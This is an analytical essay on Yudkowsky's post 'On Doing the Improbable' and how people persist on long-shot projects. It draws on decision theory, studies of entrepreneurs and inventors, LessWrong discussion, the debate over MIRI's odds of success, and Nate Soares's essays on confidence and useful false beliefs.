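# Yudkowsky's "On Doing the Improbable" and persisting on long-shot projects

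## The 2018 post and the evidence for its claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, including systems more capable than people. Many readers know Yudkowsky better for the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on how to reason well, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a book-length fan fiction begun in 2010 whose Harry is a committed rationalist.

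In October 2018 Yudkowsky published "On Doing the Improbable", a post of about 300 words, on Facebook and on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality. The post is about long shots, projects that will probably fail but would be very valuable if they succeeded. Yudkowsky had noticed that most people abandon a project unless they think it will probably succeed, and he wanted to know whether any group had found an honest way around this.

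### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky starts from his own work on the Sequences, his fan fiction and alignment research. He thinks most people would have dropped any of these after the first few months of real difficulty, unless they had given it roughly ten times the odds he gave it at the outset. He adds that nobody can reach estimates that high by good reasoning.

Yudkowsky holds that a person who thinks carefully about a project can justify far more confidence than cautious onlookers would allow, perhaps a hundred times more. But a hundred times a tiny probability may still be small, and he guesses that people need to believe they have something like a 70% chance of success to keep going through bad times. That figure is their confidence threshold, the probability of success below which they stop working. He writes that continuing already takes them great effort when they see a 30% chance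 of failure.

Yudkowsky limits the claim to group projects whose members are "not personally madly driven to accomplish the thing". He originally knew of only two ways to get such people to persevere. One was bad epistemology, by which he means letting people believe false things about their chances, and the other was a leader with extraordinary charisma. After a reader, Guy Srinivasan, reminded him, he added in an edit that high pay for work on an interesting problem also produces perseverance. He did not want to cheerlead people every time he needed their help with something serious, and he asked whether anyone had solved the problem another way. Readers' proposals ranged from setting useful intermediate goals to making failure hurt less.

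### Modesty and the fan fiction

Yudkowsky uses "modesty" for the cautious onlookers' view that one should not expect to do much better than others who have tried the same thing. In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued against it through an imaginary conversation set in 2010. A sceptic called Pat Modesto finds him writing Harry Potter fan fiction and asks what good the average story with a rational character has ever done. Pat wants a reference class forecast, a prediction based on the record of similar projects.

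A masked stranger, who is clearly Yudkowsky from 2014, then describes how the story fared. By the start of 2014 it had more reviews than any of the 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on its host site and at least 15 million page views, and it had helped bring a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad to MIRI's workshops. The Yudkowsky of 2010 puts the chance of an outcome at least that good at about 10%. Pat proposes 0.1% and considers even that generous. The two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, the same factor that appears in the 2018 post.

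Yudkowsky objects that a sceptic can nearly always find a reference class that implies failure, so Pat's forecast depends on who picks the class. He also objects that Pat's warning that being wrong feels just like being right applies equally to people who are right, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Yudkowsky prefers to look at the particulars. He believed that other authors put hardly any effort into making clever characters reason well, so he could learn little from their record about what an author who did make the effort could achieve. He grants that this doesn't guarantee success and only means that he tries and sees what happens.

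This is a reasonable reply to Pat, but the example is weaker evidence than it first seems. If both forecasts had been written down in 2010, the story's success would have favoured the 10% estimate over the 0.1% estimate by a hundred to one. But Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he knew the result, and the stranger concedes that he would worry about hindsight bias. Yudkowsky also picked a project that had worked.

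The fan fiction is also an odd model of persistence at low odds because Yudkowsky had reasons to continue that did not depend on the 10%, whereas someone who joins another person's difficult project may have no such reasons. In the dialogue, he writes it in his off hours, quickly and with little mental energy, partly to find out why a nonfiction book was going so slowly. He also describes a habit of planning "on the mainline", which means justifying work by what it contributes if events take their normal course.

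### When low odds should matter

The standard way to decide whether a long shot deserves more work is to calculate its expected value, the probability of success multiplied by what success is worth. Suppose success is worth 100, failure is worth nothing, and the best other use of the time is sure to yield 10. If the probability of success is *p*, continuing is worth 100*p*, so it beats the alternative whenever *p* is above 10%.

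Continuing is worth 70 at a 70% chance of success and 30 at a 30% chance. Both exceed the alternative's value of 10, so the person should continue in either case. Someone who requires 70% confidence would leave at 30% and give up 20 units of expected value. At 7%, continuing is worth only 7, so the person should stop.

If other people need odds of about 70%, and that is about ten times the odds Yudkowsky began with, then he began at about 7%. He never gives this figure, which is inferred from two rough numbers. In the example, working at 7% would make sense only if success were worth more than about 143. Whether 7% is enough depends on the size of the prize and on what else the person could be doing, so the general lesson cannot be to ignore low odds.

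The break-even probability is the value of the alternative divided by the value of success. A threshold of 70% is therefore correct when the alternative is worth 70% as much as success, which must be true of many ordinary jobs. The threshold also depends on whose values are counted. A project might be worth 100 to the world but 14 to a member who could get 10 elsewhere, which puts that member's break-even point at 10/14, or 71%. Yudkowsky describes the behaviour he sees as poor decision theory, but it is sound for this member, judged by the member's own interests. Another member might privately doubt that the project is worth 100, find it awkward to tell the organiser, and later report a lack of motivation. An organiser watching people leave could easily mistake either member for someone who cannot bear a 30% chance of failure.

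People also quit because they have lowered their estimate of the odds. Several bad months are evidence, and a person who began at 40% may sensibly have dropped to 5%, but people can also lower their estimate too far. Lucas and Nordgren (2015) argue that people generally underestimate how much persistence will help them on creative tasks, because creative thinking feels laborious and they take that feeling as a sign that further ideas will be hard to find. If that is right, some people who seem to need high odds to continue are instead underestimating their odds, and the remedy would be a more accurate estimate.

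Testing the 70% guess properly would require knowing what odds people gave when they quit, what they thought success was worth, and what else they could have done. Yudkowsky offers no data, and the research on founders and inventors measures only parts of this.

### Founders who already believe they will win

The best-known numbers come from small businesses. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) surveyed 2,994 members of an American small-business federation who had become owners in 1984 or 1985. About 64% had started their firms and 30% had bought them, and the median owner had been in business for a year. Owners rated the odds of "your business" succeeding from 0 to 10, and then the odds of any business like it.

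On average, the owners rated their own chances of success at 8.1 out of 10 and those of similar businesses at 5.9. About 81% put their own chances at 7 or better, and a third chose 10. Earlier studies of business survival suggested that fewer than half of new firms last more than five years under the same owner. Nine measures of preparation, including education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves.

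Four owners in five stood at or above 70%, which fits Yudkowsky's guess well. But the survey reached only people who already owned a business, so it cannot show whether owners needed confidence to continue or whether confidence had led them to start. There is good reason to suspect the latter. Nesta's *Optimism and entrepreneurship* describes a survey in which 6,000 American entrepreneurs were more optimistic than people of similar age, wealth and education. In *Success and risk factors in the pre-startup phase*, a study of people still trying to set up a firm, the perceived risk of the market helped to predict who got started and who gave up. Much of the selection for confidence may therefore happen before people own a business.

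Cooper and colleagues lean towards another explanation, which is that people exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it. Psychologists call this post-decisional bolstering. If they are right, people are confident because they have already committed, and their confidence may not be what keeps them committed.

Some of the survey's details don't fit well with a firm threshold at 70%. Nearly a fifth of the owners put their odds below 7 out of 10, and about one in twenty put them below even, yet all of them were still in business. If owners with low estimates were quitting in large numbers, owners who had been in business longer should be more confident. But Cooper and colleagues found that owners who had just begun were as optimistic as those who had been in business for sixteen months or more. This is only weak evidence against a threshold, because owners who stayed may have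 grown less confident over time, which would mask the effect. Founders are also the wrong people for a direct test, because the median owner worked 60 hours a week or more, which is closer to the "madly driven" person whom Yudkowsky left out than to the ordinary member he had in mind.

The decision researchers Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo suggested how high thresholds and inflated odds might go together. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), they argue that decision makers treat each problem as unique. This makes them too cautious, because they overlook how risks even out over many choices, and also too optimistic, because they forecast from their own plan and neglect the statistics of earlier attempts. These biases have opposite effects, so a person who would refuse a project with a 30% chance of success can happily take it on after forecasting 80%. That would be an example of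 the bad epistemology Yudkowsky describes, even though no leader had arranged it.

Kahneman and Lovallo illustrate the point with a group project. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the members each estimated that finishing a draft would take between 18 and 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then tried to recall comparable teams. He said about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team took this to mean an even chance of failure and a very long wait. Although nobody thought that was an acceptable basis for continuing, nobody proposed stopping. They quietly stopped discussing the forecast and finished about eight years later.

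This is only an anecdote, and the prospect of seven more years may have mattered more to the team than the chance of failure. Still, it is closer to the situation in Yudkowsky's post than any survey of business owners, because it describes a team that included forecasting experts and kept working by ignoring the odds.

### What people do with bad news

Inventors who receive a poor assessment are a better test, because their odds have, in effect, just fallen. Thomas Åstebro and colleagues studied such inventors in *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (2007), using data from a Canadian programme that assesses the commercial prospects of inventions. Kahneman describes the research in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and calls the programme's forecasts of failure remarkably accurate. After the programme advised them to stop, 29% of inventors kept spending money on their inventions and 51%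 kept spending time on them.

Among inventors who had received the advice, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Earlier spending mattered too. An inventor who had spent $10,000 before the advice typically spent another $10,000 after it. Overconfidence in one's own judgment made no difference. Gordon Adomdza's thesis on inventors who had consulted a Canadian agency, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, also found an effect of optimism and none of overconfidence. The more time inventors had given to an invention, the more readily they discounted the experts.

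Belief in success goes with persistence, as Yudkowsky supposed, but sunk costs also keep people at work, and they are no better a reason to continue than a false forecast. The comparison between optimists and pessimists also gives no figure to compare with his 70%. The inventors who stopped were probably right to. The Long and Short's *Ideas Aren't Everything*, which gives the sample as 780 inventors, reports that only 7% of inventions reach the market and that 60% of those lose money. Fewer than 3 in 100 inventions therefore reach the market without losing money, and a person would need a very large prize to go on at those odds.

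Kahneman notes a drawback to replacing optimism with accuracy. Confident people find it easier to obtain resources and keep up their employees' morale, which improves their chances of success. An inflated forecast may therefore raise the real odds somewhat, but it is very unlikely to raise them from 7% to 70%.

A later study, Howell's *Learning from Feedback* (2021), comes closer to isolating the effect of bad news. It used data from 87 competitions for new ventures, 34 of which privately told founders how they ranked against the other entrants. Because weak ventures fold more often whether or not founders learn their rank, Howell tested whether the gap in abandonment between lower-ranked and higher-ranked losers was wider where founders knew their rank. Learning of a poor rank raised abandonment by about 13%. The effect came quickly and was larger where the ranking was more precise.

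That response is real but modest. If most founders had been working just above a sharp threshold, a bad ranking would probably have driven out many more of them, although a rank is not a probability and nobody knows how much it changed their estimates. Founders of riskier ventures reacted less than others, perhaps because people who choose long shots allow for bad news in advance, or perhaps because they are less sensitive to it.

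Only the laboratory studies control what people believe about their chances from the start. Weiner (1969), in *Thoughts and Actions Associated with Achievement Motivation*, reviews an experiment by the psychologist Norman Feather, who gave people an impossible task and described it as either easy or very difficult. People with a strong need to achieve persisted longer when they thought the task was easy, as Yudkowsky would predict. People with a weak need to achieve persisted longer when they thought it was very difficult. Weiner suggests that this is because failing at something hard brings less shame.

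Feather (1963), in *Persistence at a difficult task with alternative task of intermediate difficulty*, tested 60 men one at a time on another insoluble task, which he presented as very difficult. They could switch to a task of intermediate difficulty whenever they liked. Among men with a high need to achieve and little anxiety about tests, those who began with higher estimates of success lasted longer. Among men with a low need to achieve and a lot of anxiety, the initial estimate was unrelated to how long they stayed. Working alone on a puzzle is very different from being on a team in the third year of a research project, but these results make a single threshold for "most people" implausible. Two recruits who both put the chance of success at 30% may behave quite differently when the work goes badly, and an organiser cannot tell from their forecasts alone which of them will stay.

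## Arranging a project so that people stay with it

It is worth asking whether someone has a good reason to stay on a long shot before an organiser tries to motivate them to stay. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised this objection, asking why people should keep working on a project if they aren't driven to accomplish it, aren't paid for it and don't think it is likely to succeed.

People working on a long shot may not feel how much is at stake. A reader pointed out that people's anticipation of a payoff may not grow in proportion to its size. Few people feel a thousand times more eager to save a thousand lives than to save one. So a project can be worth the work without motivating them.

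Disbelief, however, looks much the same from outside. A commenter illustrated this with a dialogue between Alice and Bob. Alice tells Bob that Project X is very important and gives her reasons. Bob finds them dubious but can't explain why, so he says he is convinced. He then has no good excuse to refuse, so he agrees to work on it. Later Alice asks why he hasn't done anything. Bob thinks it would look bad to admit he never believed her, so he blames his motivation. Alice promises to find a way around the problem, and Bob is relieved.

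Nothing Alice does about Bob's motivation will help, and Bob may be right to hold back. The commenter mentioned "epistemic learned helplessness", the blogger Scott Alexander's term for not acting on an argument even when one can't refute it. This habit is often sensible, because clever people can argue convincingly for many false conclusions.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky with an example from AI alignment. Suppose someone thinks the work has a 30% chance of success, would be eager to do it at 70%, and agrees on reflection that the difference shouldn't change the decision. The commenter argued that if this person can't find the motivation at 30%, something has gone wrong. The argument excluded people who find the work so unpleasant that they shouldn't be doing it anyway.

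Alice could use the same comparison as a test by asking Bob whether he would want to do the work if the odds were 70%. If he wouldn't, the low odds aren't what is stopping him, and she should find out what he thinks the project is worth and what he would rather be doing. She would do better to ask before he agrees to anything, while he can still answer without embarrassment.

Even someone who believes in the prize may be right to leave a project if the problem has no solution. A commenter recalled a Russian saying that it is hard to find a black cat in a dark room when there is no cat. Months of fruitless work might mean the problem needs more time, or that nobody will ever solve it.

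A person can partly answer this question by estimating beforehand how long the problem should take to solve if it can be solved. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 25% chance that anyone could design a certain bridge within the budget. If a design is possible, she gives herself a two-thirds chance of finding it within a year. After a year without a design, she should put the chance that one exists at 10%. But if she had no idea how long a feasible design would take, she would learn very little from the failed year.

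*σ-driven project management* (2022) describes a model for projects that give no feedback until they suddenly finish, and that are all worth the same if they succeed. The time a project takes follows a log-normal distribution, so the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, and σ measures the curve's width. A team should almost always finish what it starts when σ is low, but should abandon many projects when σ is high, as in a research lab.

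If projects have a median duration of one year, a new one has a 50% chance of finishing in its first year. With a σ of 0.25, a project still unfinished after that year has a better than 99% chance of finishing in the next. With a σ of 1.5, the chance is only 36% in the second year and, if the project is still unfinished, 28% in the third. In that case the team would do better to drop the late project and start a new one, provided an equally valuable one is available. Someone working on the only known approach to an important problem may not have one.

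### Pay, smaller goals and early feedback

If the person does have reason to stay, pay is the simplest way to help, because a salary arrives whether or not the project succeeds. The member in the earlier example would personally gain 14 from success and could get 10 elsewhere. Without pay, this member should leave when the chance of success falls below 71%. A salary worth 6 lowers that threshold to 4/14, or about 29%, without requiring the member to believe anything false.

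Pay suits organisations that already have money and need ordinary, capable people for years. One commenter doubted that it would be enough, because people who see no clear path to victory can become demoralised even when they are well off. Many long-shot projects are also at an early stage, when it is hard to raise enough money for the staff to stop worrying about it. And a salary gives Bob another reason to keep his doubts to himself.

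An organiser can also divide the work into smaller goals. A commenter interviewed a couple of people who had done product management, or something like it, at San Francisco Bay Area technology companies. They agreed that nobody could run a project there without forecasting near-certain success. They got around this by choosing a medium-sized objective that the team could almost certainly achieve, that would probably be of some use in itself, and that would bring a more ambitious goal closer. The team then worked towards the ambitious goal through a series of these objectives.

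Dividing a project into steps that are each useful on their own can keep people above their confidence threshold without overstating the odds. If a project has 25 steps, and each has a 90% chance of success once the previous one is complete, the chance of completing them all is 0.9^25, or about 7%. Someone who would never join a project with 7% odds may happily work on the next step at 90%. If the team stops at the twelfth step, it still has eleven useful results.

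The organiser should still tell people the odds for the whole project, since they may care about the final goal and have other ways to spend the years. The method works badly when most of the difficulty lies in one step that nobody can divide. A team might complete twenty easy steps and then reach a problem it could never have solved. Trying the hardest part early would reveal this sooner, but it would also remove the early successes that were supposed to keep people going. A group that keeps choosing achievable goals may also drift into an easier project without deciding to.

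Setting smaller goals can also bring feedback sooner. One commenter suspected that people particularly dislike working long and hard with no feedback until the end, when they will probably fail. A novelist who publishes chapter by chapter can find out quite soon whether anyone likes the book.

In STVP's *Painless Failure* (2024), a talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, the speaker recommends "pretotyping", which means testing an idea quickly and cheaply before building the product. A failed $20 test hurts much less than spending three years and $25 million on something people do not want. One example is a student proposal to buy packaged sushi near its expiry date for a quarter of its price and sell it for half. Selling a few boxes from a stall would be enough to find out fairly soon whether anybody wanted it.

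Early feedback can make a bad bet worth taking. The earlier project had a 7% chance of a success worth 100, so its expected gain was 7, less than the 10 that the time could yield elsewhere. Suppose a test that takes a tenth of the time would expose four in five doomed attempts and never reject one that was going to succeed. The project would then pass about 26% of the time. The test uses time worth 1, and the remaining work uses time worth 9 but is necessary only after a pass, so the expected value of the time spent falls from 10 to about 3.3, while the expected gain is still 7.

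A project that passes has a 27% chance of success. That makes it well worth finishing, but a person who needs 70% confidence would still want to leave. Early feedback is therefore more reliable for deciding whether to continue than for raising morale. Howell found that founders who learned they had ranked poorly were more likely to abandon their ventures, so an organiser who introduces honest tests should expect some people to leave.

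Some work also gives no clear signals of how it is going. *Useful vices for wicked problems* describes trying to write about a topic while still learning about it. A week after the deadline, the piece may seem to need one more week when it really needs twelve. A small test of whether readers want the finished piece would not help the writer much to judge progress.

Feedback from other people can partly fill the gap, and it need not be praise. One commenter, who had tried working alone and couldn't, needed the work to matter to somebody now. Cheering made this person uncomfortable, because people often cheer when they want something. Having someone find small bugs in the work helped much more.

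### Making failure easier to bear

A commenter who had persuaded people to try things they thought too unlikely to work said that doing so was mostly a matter of making failure hurt less. A novelist whose book fails may conclude that the risk was reasonable and that another risky idea might succeed, or that it was arrogant to try and everyone who advised caution was right. An even chance of failure is far more frightening to someone who expects to draw the harsher conclusion.

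Telling such a person to take the generous view rarely works. The person may agree that it sounds better, privately keep believing the harsher one, and report a lack of motivation. The commenter thought an organiser must understand the fear well enough to state it as the person would before the two can discuss whether one failure is really such strong evidence about the person's abilities.

This approach suits people who believe a project is worthwhile but dread what failure would imply about them. It fits Weiner's suggestion that failing at something hard brings less shame. It may help only to a limited extent, even for people who accept the reasoning. One reader credited Yudkowsky's post with encouraging them to make more applications and requests that would probably fail. They had more failures and several unexpected successes, but a failure could still spoil their mood for days or weeks.

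An organiser can also encourage persistence too much. Another commenter compared interviewing for jobs with gambling. Repeated rejections can feel like repeated lost bets, but the applicant should often try again, while the gambler should usually stop. There are also jobs that most people shouldn't apply for, so somebody has to check the odds before offering encouragement.

One commenter proposed a theory called "Successful Failure", which holds that people will persist on a project that will probably fail if and only if they expect failure to leave them with something of value, such as friends, skills, lessons, honour or a healthy salary. This would explain why pay works and why an organiser might stress what people will learn.

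The consolation for failure has to be large enough to keep people on the project. If the unpaid member would gain 14 from success and could get 10 elsewhere, then at a 30% chance of success the member should stay only if failure is worth at least 8.3. At 7%, failure must be worth 9.7. So at very low odds, the project has to be nearly as good for the member as the alternative even if it fails. Few friendships or new skills will be worth that much unless the member wanted them anyway.

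The "only if" is doubtful as well. One commenter noted that people will attempt improbable things when they would otherwise lose everything, and gave expensive cancer treatment as a likely example. The patient doesn't need failure to be rewarding, because the alternative is so bad. Another commenter stuck with unlikely projects to leave a legacy, at least until sunk costs took over, but thought this motive worked less well for someone making a small contribution to a big project.

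Still, the proposal is a useful guide to choosing and designing projects for the members Yudkowsky had in mind, who lack drive. The founders of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, first tried to start something similar in 2016. They couldn't get sustained funding and gave up for more than a year before founding the organisation in 2018. If they learned anything from the first attempt that helped with the second, the failure had some value, though nobody can be sure how much.

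However, people may start working for the consolation benefits instead of the project's goal. A researcher who stays for the publications, for example, has a reason to choose publishable questions over the ones the project most needs answered. An organiser should therefore prefer benefits that come from doing the main work well, such as skill at that work.

### Bundling small long shots

A later post on LessWrong applied Yudkowsky's problem to people who experiment on their own habits. Its author recommended bundling, or judging many small long shots together by the chance that at least one succeeds. He believed the idea was already well known, possibly from poker, but couldn't find a source. At a workshop of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, he had also heard advice to try lots of things. The staff expected people to repeat what worked and forget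 the rest, but he had hesitated to try things that seemed unlikely to work.

He had in mind experiments that take perhaps 10 to 100 hours, risk little besides the time, and have about a 10% chance of a noticeable long-term benefit. With twelve independent experiments, the chance that all fail is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 72%. That is just above Yudkowsky's guess of 70%, and eleven experiments would give about 69%.

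Bundling changes how the odds feel but not the expected value of each experiment. Twelve experiments would take 120 to 1,200 hours and produce 1.2 successes on average, so each success would take an average of 100 to 1,000 hours. If the benefits aren't worth that much time, doing twelve experiments is a larger mistake than doing one.

The 72% also depends on the experiments being independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a person's whole approach is misguided and every experiment will fail, and that otherwise each experiment has a 20% chance of success. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the twelve succeeds drops to about 47%.

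The author listed his own experiments, and about half had succeeded. He admitted that he was more likely to include experiments that worked than ones he would rather forget. A person with a true success rate of 10% would get a similar list by remembering every success and one failure in nine, so the list can't show that his estimate of 10% was too low. He also judges his investments in bundles, often of hundreds of trades. Each trade has close to an even chance of making a profit, so he can't distinguish any single result from luck and would find it discouraging to assess them one by one.

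None of this helps much with a single project that nobody can repeat, because a bundle of one has the same odds as the project itself. A researcher might bundle different approaches to the same problem, but if each takes three years, twelve would take 36 years. Adding unrelated projects would raise the chance that something succeeds, but a successful exercise routine would not replace what the research would have achieved.

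A funder can accept long odds more easily than a member of the project can. A commenter cited venture capital as a field where investors back founders who have less than a 30% chance of success and still work incredibly hard. The investors hold shares in many companies, while a founder usually has only one. Most of the owners whom Cooper and colleagues surveyed put their own chances far above 30%, so the founders' hard work may depend on the overconfidence that Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

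Repetition is harmful when one failure ends everything. *You must on average be improving to not guarantee failure* considers an endless series of independent trials in which a person loses at the first failure. With a 90% chance of success each time, the person has a 28% chance of getting through twelve trials and is sure to fail eventually. Improvement prevents certain failure only if it is fast enough. If the chance of failure falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, eventual failure is still certain. If it falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, with the denominators rising as squares, the person has an even chance of never failing.

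### The cost to honest feedback

*The LessWrong 2018 Review* later invited readers to consider which of the site's 2018 posts had held up over time. A commenter who hoped to say more about Yudkowsky's post during the review was surprised that most of the earlier discussion had been about how to motivate people. They were more alarmed by what the need for confidence might do to people's judgement.

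If doubt makes people quit, anyone who wants a project to continue has a reason to keep quiet about its chances. Suppose five friends privately put the chances at 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 75%, an average of 30%. If only the most hopeful friend feels free to give a number, the organiser hears 75% and may reasonably take the others' silence for agreement. The product managers' employers create a similar problem when they approve only projects with near-certain forecasts, because a manager with an honest forecast of 40% must change either the project or the forecast.

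The commenter expected the damage to spread beyond any one project. People form beliefs about what they can achieve partly from how their friends talk about their own and other people's plans. Those beliefs affect which projects they start and what they tell others who ask for their opinion.

The commenter had faced this with friends whose projects seemed unlikely to work but were still the right thing for them to do. Some had a high expected value, and others would teach skills the friend could use next time. The commenter knew people who would insist on always sharing such an opinion, and thought those people might be right. But a friend who hears an honest estimate of 20% still has to get up the next day and do the work, and the commenter did not know how to reconcile giving the estimate with the friend's need to keep working.

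## Working while believing that success is unlikely

A person who accepts an honest estimate of a 20% chance of success may still be able to work each day without letting it interfere. Several years before Yudkowsky's 2018 post, people around MIRI argued about whether he could do this or needed to believe the odds were good.

### The dispute over MIRI's chances

The argument took place in a LessWrong thread, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, before Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Yudkowsky said that success most obviously meant building a "friendly" AI, his term at the time for an advanced AI that is safe and benefits people. He expected paying researchers to lead to progress, as it does in ordinary mathematics, especially since almost nobody else was working on the problem. A reader objected that progress was not the same as success,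 because getting 80% of the way would be worthless if someone else built a dangerous AI first.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to estimate such probabilities. Some things that look impossible turn out to be possible, and he thought people find out which ones by working on the problem and watching for opportunities. He called this "heroic epistemology", though he mainly meant that he rejected modesty.

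Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, wanted to see positive evidence. He wrote that overconfidence may motivate entrepreneurs, but that this doesn't make it accurate or give others a reason to share it. He also recalled Yudkowsky saying, when asked about the odds, that he needed to believe in success to do productive work. Yudkowsky denied that he would ever say this, "even at age 16".

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, had been present, and her account fell between the other two. She said that Yudkowsky had never endorsed holding false beliefs, but that he had said several times, in words she couldn't recall exactly, that it would be hard to do top research while estimating a 1% chance of success. He had also avoided giving estimates and had sometimes discouraged others from discussing them. Salamon admitted that she had been a little afraid of disturbing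 his motivation, so even people who worked on reasoning professionally shared the reluctance to give honest feedback.

Finding it hard to work on something with a 1% chance of success does not make a person's estimate wrong, but it gives them a motive to stop checking once they reach a comfortable number. Shulman had some evidence that Yudkowsky might have done this. Yudkowsky's views on many partly separate questions, such as how competent other AI researchers were and how productive a small MIRI team could be, consistently implied that he would have a large impact. If five such questions were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five favouring a large impact would be 1 in 32. However, people who already hold such views are the most likely to start or join an organisation like MIRI, so the pattern could arise without wishful thinking.

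Yudkowsky found the question annoying because an honest answer would make him look arrogant. He thought it reasonable to go ahead and let others debate the odds afterwards. He also argued that donors could compare the plausibility of different plans without putting absolute numbers on them. This works for a donor choosing between two equally expensive approaches to the same problem, who only needs to know which is more likely to succeed. It fails when the alternative is quite different, because the donor then has to know whether the odds are above the break-even point.

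Shulman thought that MIRI could justify its work without claiming a medium probability of success. He estimated that a 10% chance of preventing a global catastrophe would be worth trillions of dollars, so a charity of MIRI's size could be worth funding even if its chance were far lower. People had already spent more than $100 million on the danger from asteroids, although he put the annual risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs at around one in 100 million. His argument is a good reason not to inflate the estimate, but it doesn't help someone who believes the low estimate and can't find the motivation to start work.

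### Useful beliefs that are false

Nate Soares, who later led MIRI, wrote several essays about this difficulty in 2014 and 2015. He does not seem to have replied directly to Yudkowsky's 2018 post, so the essays are best read as independent work.

The most provocative work, *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), describes three techniques that Soares knew would look irrational. The mildest is to treat a means as an end. He imagines a woman who wants to be a rock star and practises the sitar only because she has to. She cuts corners, and her songs are dull. If she came to love making music for its own sake, she would practise in every spare hour and probably have a better chance of becoming a star.

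This technique suits long shots because enjoying the daily work doesn't depend on the odds of success, and it doesn't require a false belief. But a musician who uses it may come to prefer music that nobody else wants to hear, much as a researcher can drift towards publishable questions.

Soares's second technique is to keep a false belief in a mental compartment and use it only when it helps. He thought it moderately probable that he could eventually understand any idea another human had understood. When he was badly out of his depth in technical material, he acted as if this were certain. While studying, he told himself that his willpower never ran out, which he knew to be false. When he began to feel tired, he used this belief to dismiss the first excuse to stop, but he did not force himself to continue once he was exhausted.

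In the third technique, the false belief is always active rather than compartmentalized. Soares had convinced his intuitions that a dangerous AI would arrive within about 15 years, though his considered view was that it would take decades and that other outcomes were possible. He did this to help himself specialise. If a problem deserves 30% of the world's effort, it is better for 30% of researchers to work on it full time than for every researcher to give it 30% of their time. But he found it hard to work on only one problem when several others felt nearly as important, and believing in a short deadline removed the temptation to divide his effort.

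Yudkowsky objected to letting people believe false things about their chances, and Soares's techniques do this to different degrees. Soares's belief that he could understand any idea concerned his abilities, and he used it after deciding to study. The false certainty would do little damage if he returned to his real estimate whenever he had to decide whether to continue a project. Making that decision while still relying on the false certainty would be the mistake Yudkowsky had in mind.

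The imaginary deadline is much harder to defend. Soares warned that intuitions take over whenever a person isn't paying attention. Suppose one research programme would take 10 years and another would take 25 but was more likely to work. Someone who feels that only 15 years remain may dismiss the longer programme without comparing the two. Soares did not generally recommend this technique, and he listed guilt, intense stress and cognitive dissonance among its possible side effects.

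Keeping a false belief contained may also be hard. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky imagines someone telling a geologist that a pebble from a driveway came from a beach. The liar may not know which features of the pebble contradict the story. False beliefs can conflict with a person's other knowledge in the same way, and the person may have to distort more of that knowledge to protect them. *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality* describes how people may also avoid a whole subject because thinking about it would threaten the belief. Someone protecting a certainty that they can solve any problem might put off asking whether work on the current one is going badly.

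One reader of *Dark Arts of Rationality* suggested making the boundary clearer with an amulet, worn only while using the false belief. Another thought that calling a belief false but useful stops people from asking why it is useful and whether a true belief would work better. The musician, for example, could learn to feel that the way to become a star is to concentrate on the music and not look for immediate results. This belief is true, and it directs her attention to the same place as the false one.

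Soares eventually agreed with the critics. He added a note disclaiming the essay and saying that people can get all the benefits it describes without compromising their beliefs.

### Confidence in the method

His later essays mostly try to do this. One describes a habit he calls "confidence all the way up". Friends found him confident, sometimes arrogant, even though he was usually the first person in a conversation to give error bars. He explained that he met each doubt with confidence in something more general. If he was unsure of a conclusion, he trusted his analysis. If he doubted the analysis, he trusted his way of reasoning, and if he doubted that, he trusted his friends to make him notice the mistake. If even they failed, he accepted that he would fail too.

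Soares illustrates this with the question of how a society can break up monopolies. Some people are so sure they won't find the right answer that they offer none. Soares would instead come up with several bad answers, work out what was wrong with each, and use what he learned.

A researcher can be confident in her method while believing that her project will probably fail. She might be 90% sure that she would recognise a failing approach within a year, but only 7% sure that the project will succeed. She still has good reason to keep working, because she expects either to make progress or to learn that she should change direction. A year of failure need not shake her confidence in her method if she expected most approaches to fail.

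If she changes direction ten times and learns nothing useful from any attempt, she should start to doubt the method as well. It helps to decide beforehand what would count as a warning. Yudkowsky and Shulman tried to do this by discussing what achievement would show that Shulman was underestimating MIRI. Shulman proposed that independent experts judge the output of MIRI's research workshops. Yudkowsky thought academics would be terrible judges of anything that lacked overwhelming evidence. Both had a point, but other people have little reason to trust a method that only its user can assess.

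The evidence that this attitude sustains effort is also thin. Soares reports that eight of the ten most competent people he had met seemed to have it. He doesn't say how common it was among people who failed, so the figure can't show that the attitude helps. Among the inventors whom Åstebro and colleagues studied, optimism was associated with persistence, but overconfidence in their own judgment was not. Soares means something better calibrated than overconfidence, but the result is a reason to doubt that trusting one's own reasoning can replace hope of success.

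### Recklessness and defiance

Soares comes closest to Yudkowsky's question when he writes about recklessness. He groups it with desperation and defiance as "dubious virtues", since all three can easily do harm. As a student he ran an entrepreneurship club, where two kinds of would-be founder often asked for advice, and he thought both were doomed. Some were naive and thought they were about to build the next Facebook. Others were competent programmers with decent ideas, such as an app to help couples communicate, but they knew that most start-ups fail and could not commit.

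He wanted people to combine the second group's judgement with the first group's energy. A person should choose the best path available, pursue it as hard as possible and switch as soon as a better one appears. Low odds make a better path more likely to turn up soon, but they are no reason to work less hard. The programmer might give the app a 10% chance, work on it wholeheartedly for three months and then compare it with the alternatives again.

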